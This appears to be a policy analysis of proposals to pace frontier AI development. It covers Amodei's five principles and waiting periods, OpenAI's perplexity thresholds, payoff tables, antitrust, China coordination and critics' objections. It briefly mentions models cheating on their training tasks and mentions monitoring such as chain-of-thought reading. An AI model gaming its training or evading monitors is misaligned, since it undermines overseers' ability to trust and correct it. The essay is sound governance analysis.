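An auditor chosen by the developer it audits risks losing the next contract if its report is critical. American bank examiners don't face this risk, because a statute gives them access and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot choose other examiners. Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor but lets the developer choose which one, so the risk remains. A public body would remove it if it assigned each auditor for a fixed term and collected the fee from the company.

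## Limits on pace that would bind every developer

A company that waits can lose customers to competitors, even if independent checks confirm that it waited. A rule that made all competitors wait would prevent most of that loss.

### Why a common rule changes the incentive

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a finished model and a market position worth $4 billion. Each can release now or spend a few more weeks on tests. A company that releases while the other waits takes $3 billion worth of customers from its rival. Each release without the extra tests also costs each company $1 billion in expected harm, since a serious accident would damage trust in the whole industry. These figures are illustrative, and each cell gives company A's result first.

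| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | $4bn, $4bn | $0, $6bn |
| A releases at once | $6bn, $0 | $2bn, $2bn |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by releasing at once. B has the same incentive, so both release and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $4 billion if both had waited. If a law makes both wait, each earns $4 billion. Both still lose some sales during the wait, a loss the table leaves out, but neither falls behind the other.

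Cheating can undo this. If the regulator catches every violation, any fine above $2 billion makes cheating unprofitable. If it catches only a quarter of them, the fine has to exceed $8 billion, about four times the most that the EU could fine Anthropic. A regulator could instead block the model, which removes the gain, but it can only block what it knows about. A company couldn't hide a public release, but it could easily hide which model helped with a week of internal research.

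A third company, C, could be just as strong as A and B but outside the rule. If A and B wait while C releases, C takes $3 billion from each and ends up with $9 billion, leaving them with nothing. If all three release at once, each gets $1 billion. A and B would therefore lobby against the rule, even though it would reduce the number of undertested models the public faces from three to one.

C matters less if its model is weaker. A and B still prefer the rule as long as C can take less than $2 billion from each of them. A common limit therefore needs to cover only the developers that could catch up during the wait.

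### Amodei's five principles

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". On 30 November he outlined a US law based on five principles. The table follows the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary that is hostile but describes the principles in detail.

| Principle | What the law would do |
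|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, to disclose serious incidents, and to share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks, and let the government block training, internal deployment or release if the risk is unacceptable |
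| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to admit them |
| Speed limit | Ban the use of a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pacing the frontier | Have an agency set capability thresholds with required safeguards, and block models that are too capable for the safeguards they have |

Under the testing principle, the government could block a model only if somebody found an unacceptable risk. Under the pacing principle, the agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if nobody had shown an imminent danger, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer.

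Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A cap would be easier to measure, but it would miss improvements in algorithms, and it would stop companies with excellent safeguards as well as those with none. He suggests the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the agency.

He also wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's position in June was slightly different. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that Congress could override state laws on frontier safety if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

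### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The reaction here is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next one faster.

Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The first five models then take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, so the fifth is ready within a year and its successors follow within days. The table shows how this schedule changes if the company must wait before starting work on each successor.

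| Wait after each model | Fifth model ready after | Shortest possible gap between later models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months | None |
| 14 days | 13.5 months | 14 days |
| 60 days | 19.6 months | 60 days |
| 90 days | 23.6 months | 90 days |

The wait makes little difference when a generation takes six months to develop, but a large difference when it would take only a week. Nobody knows whether development times will halve as the example assumes. The example also exaggerates the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

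Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may get longer.

Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the essay. The exemption makes sense because people are supposed to use the wait to study the new model, and the model may be the best tool for that. But safety work is hard to separate from other development. For example, research that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes it both safer and more useful. A company that classed every such project as safety work could carry on almost as before. The METR staff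 now embedded at Anthropic could check how the company classifies its projects, if their access allows it.

A law would also have to define "significantly more capable". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 only 48 days apart. If both models met the definition, a 60-day wait would have overlapped with the next model's release, but if neither did, the law would not have restricted the company that autumn.

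Anthropic's trial doesn't bind anyone else. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of any American company's lead, so a company seems unlikely to accept one unless its competitors had to do the same.

### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It also proposes that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

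OpenAI's reasoning is similar to that behind the payoff table. The company says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

The proposal does not specify where the limits should be or who would enforce them. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had asked governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, so it presumably wants governments involved.

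OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

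OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that much of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives his figures, and the last column below converts them into typical probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

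| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small gains in prediction have accompanied large gains in ability, so a limit would have to be precise. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the practice of reading a model's chain of thought. He thinks that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *Explained*, and that these could outpace advances in monitoring.

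### Why perplexity scores are hard to compare

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem.

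Differences in data are harder to correct. OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it kept out of training. Nobody else can repeat the test without that code, and a competitor that had it could train on it. A company whose training data resembled the test would also score better than an equally capable competitor. An independent body could write new test text and keep it secret, but it would have to cover many subjects and replace the text regularly.

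Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's results without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A company at the limit could also move its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models.

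For these reasons perplexity would work badly as the only limit, and OpenAI does not propose using it alone. It could still work as a warning sign, since a sharp fall would show that a new model needs fuller tests. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits. He also criticises Anthropic, which prefers to test capabilities directly but has not named a specific measure. According to The Vanguard USA, neither Pachocki's post nor the press coverage mentioned any other developer that had agreed to his proposal.

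### Agreements between companies

Companies might also agree on a limit without a law. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei used for his own plan two months later. Employees can't bind their employers, but their support matters. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could not enforce a decision that most of the staff opposed.

Competition law is a bigger obstacle. Amodei admits that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to hold back new models looks much like a cartel's agreement to limit output. A good purpose may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

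There is good reason for this strictness. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies could likewise agree on a low safety standard and call it responsible.

Competitors can legally lobby for a law together, and each can adopt a published standard on its own. Agreeing on which tests a model must pass is probably legally safer than agreeing on release dates, because a company that finishes the tests early can still compete. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law. If a law imposes the limit directly, companies don't need an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg has said that AI companies should police themselves without a "cartel", according to Freedom Bunker, but self-policing wouldn't change the incentives in the payoff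 table.

### Coordination with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. If Chinese companies are really that close, they are like company C in the example, and a long wait in America would let them take the lead.

One index of public models is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI has never measured a gap of less than four months, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have much stronger unreleased models. A single 90-day wait would fit within a four-month lead, but four in a row would take a year and use up the lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or depended on American models for part of their progress. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls on chips meant to preserve the lead.

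That combination makes cooperation harder. Hot Air reports that after Amodei's September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". From Beijing's point of view, Amodei is asking China to accept limits while the United States tries to keep it behind.

The two governments do share some of the concern. China's AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, and in September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Exchanging these reports may make it easier for the governments to discuss limits on pace later, though the hotline itself sets none. In May, OpenAI had supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats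 idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The Toda Peace Institute thinks coordination among democracies is not enough, and would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition.

Verification would be the hardest part of any agreement. Hot Air doubts that any Chinese company would let Western auditors in, and American companies would probably be just as unwilling to admit Chinese ones. Governments could check a cap on computing power partly from outside, because large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They could not tell from outside whether a company was using its newest model for research during a waiting period. Amodei has good reasons to prefer capability thresholds and waiting periods to compute caps at home, where evaluators can go inside the companies. But a compute cap may be the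 only one of these limits that the United States and China could verify.

### Regulators and incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials with the power to stop it. An agency could block a safe model out of caution, favour a company with friends in government, or approve a dangerous model it did not understand.

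Amodei would require a defined administrative process for blocking decisions. If that process included a deadline and a right of appeal, it would limit the damage from a mistaken block. It would help less with a mistaken approval, because the developer would not appeal and outsiders would not know enough to do so. An imperfect regulator should be compared with the current arrangement, in which the company that profits from a model decides whether it is safe.

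Critics also say that the rules would benefit established companies. Le Pogam expects that companies able to afford many lawyers will write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic had earlier called for a pause just after confidentially filing to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. Hot Air says that shared funding and personal ties make the outside evaluators too close to Anthropic.

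The field of evaluators is small, so the concern about ties is legitimate. But Hot Air offers no example of a biased assessment, and METR publicly disputed Anthropic's judgement about its own automated-research threshold during the company's public offering.

Amodei answers the charge about newcomers by saying that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air relays a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what current ones use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. If the claim is accurate, the draft would have covered many models well behind the frontier, and Anthropic could easily answer the objection by raising the threshold.

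The waiting period might hurt the leader most. If "significantly more capable" means better than any existing model, only the company in front has to wait, and others can catch up. If it means better than the company's own previous model, every company has to wait, including a newcomer that is far behind.

### Opposition in Washington

President Trump wants the United States to win the AI race and has rejected calls to slow down. The new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely, but he could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law during his term would need many Republican votes unless he changed his mind.

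Trump's objection is strongest against limits that last longer than the American lead. A shorter limit would not give that lead away, but Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period substantially, so Trump could reasonably ask what would stop the agency from extending it too far. A cap on the total length of extensions, which only Congress could raise, would address that concern but would reduce safety somewhat.

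David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that Amodei should not run Anthropic if he really thinks the most advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Amodei answers such criticism by saying that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build it safely. Sacks's argument is about whether Amodei is consistent, and a common limit could be a good idea even if the person proposing it should resign.

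### The view that these limits are too weak

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says the proposed waiting periods are "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s...*. The example with five models partly supports him. Even with a 90-day wait, a company could produce a more capable generation every three months or so, which is faster than most safety research. Amodei can reply that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point and that his capability thresholds could stop a model altogether. The thresholds therefore matter more than the wait, but he has not yet proposed numbers for them.

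Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that thresholds can work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so judging models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Putting the burden of proof on developers helps only if the regulator can recognise a bad argument. If it can't, it has to either approve weak cases or refuse every case.

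Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because of China and the benefits that people would lose. The permanent ban would need a way to measure when a model surpasses people, so it would face the problem that Westover and Sheffield describe. The temporary pause would avoid that problem, but its disadvantages would be greatest if other countries kept developing advanced AI.

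Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but does not believe Anthropic will support it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei takes the opposite position on both points in his essay, and he has promised to make legislation based on his plan one of his top priorities. To test this, Bullock proposes that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
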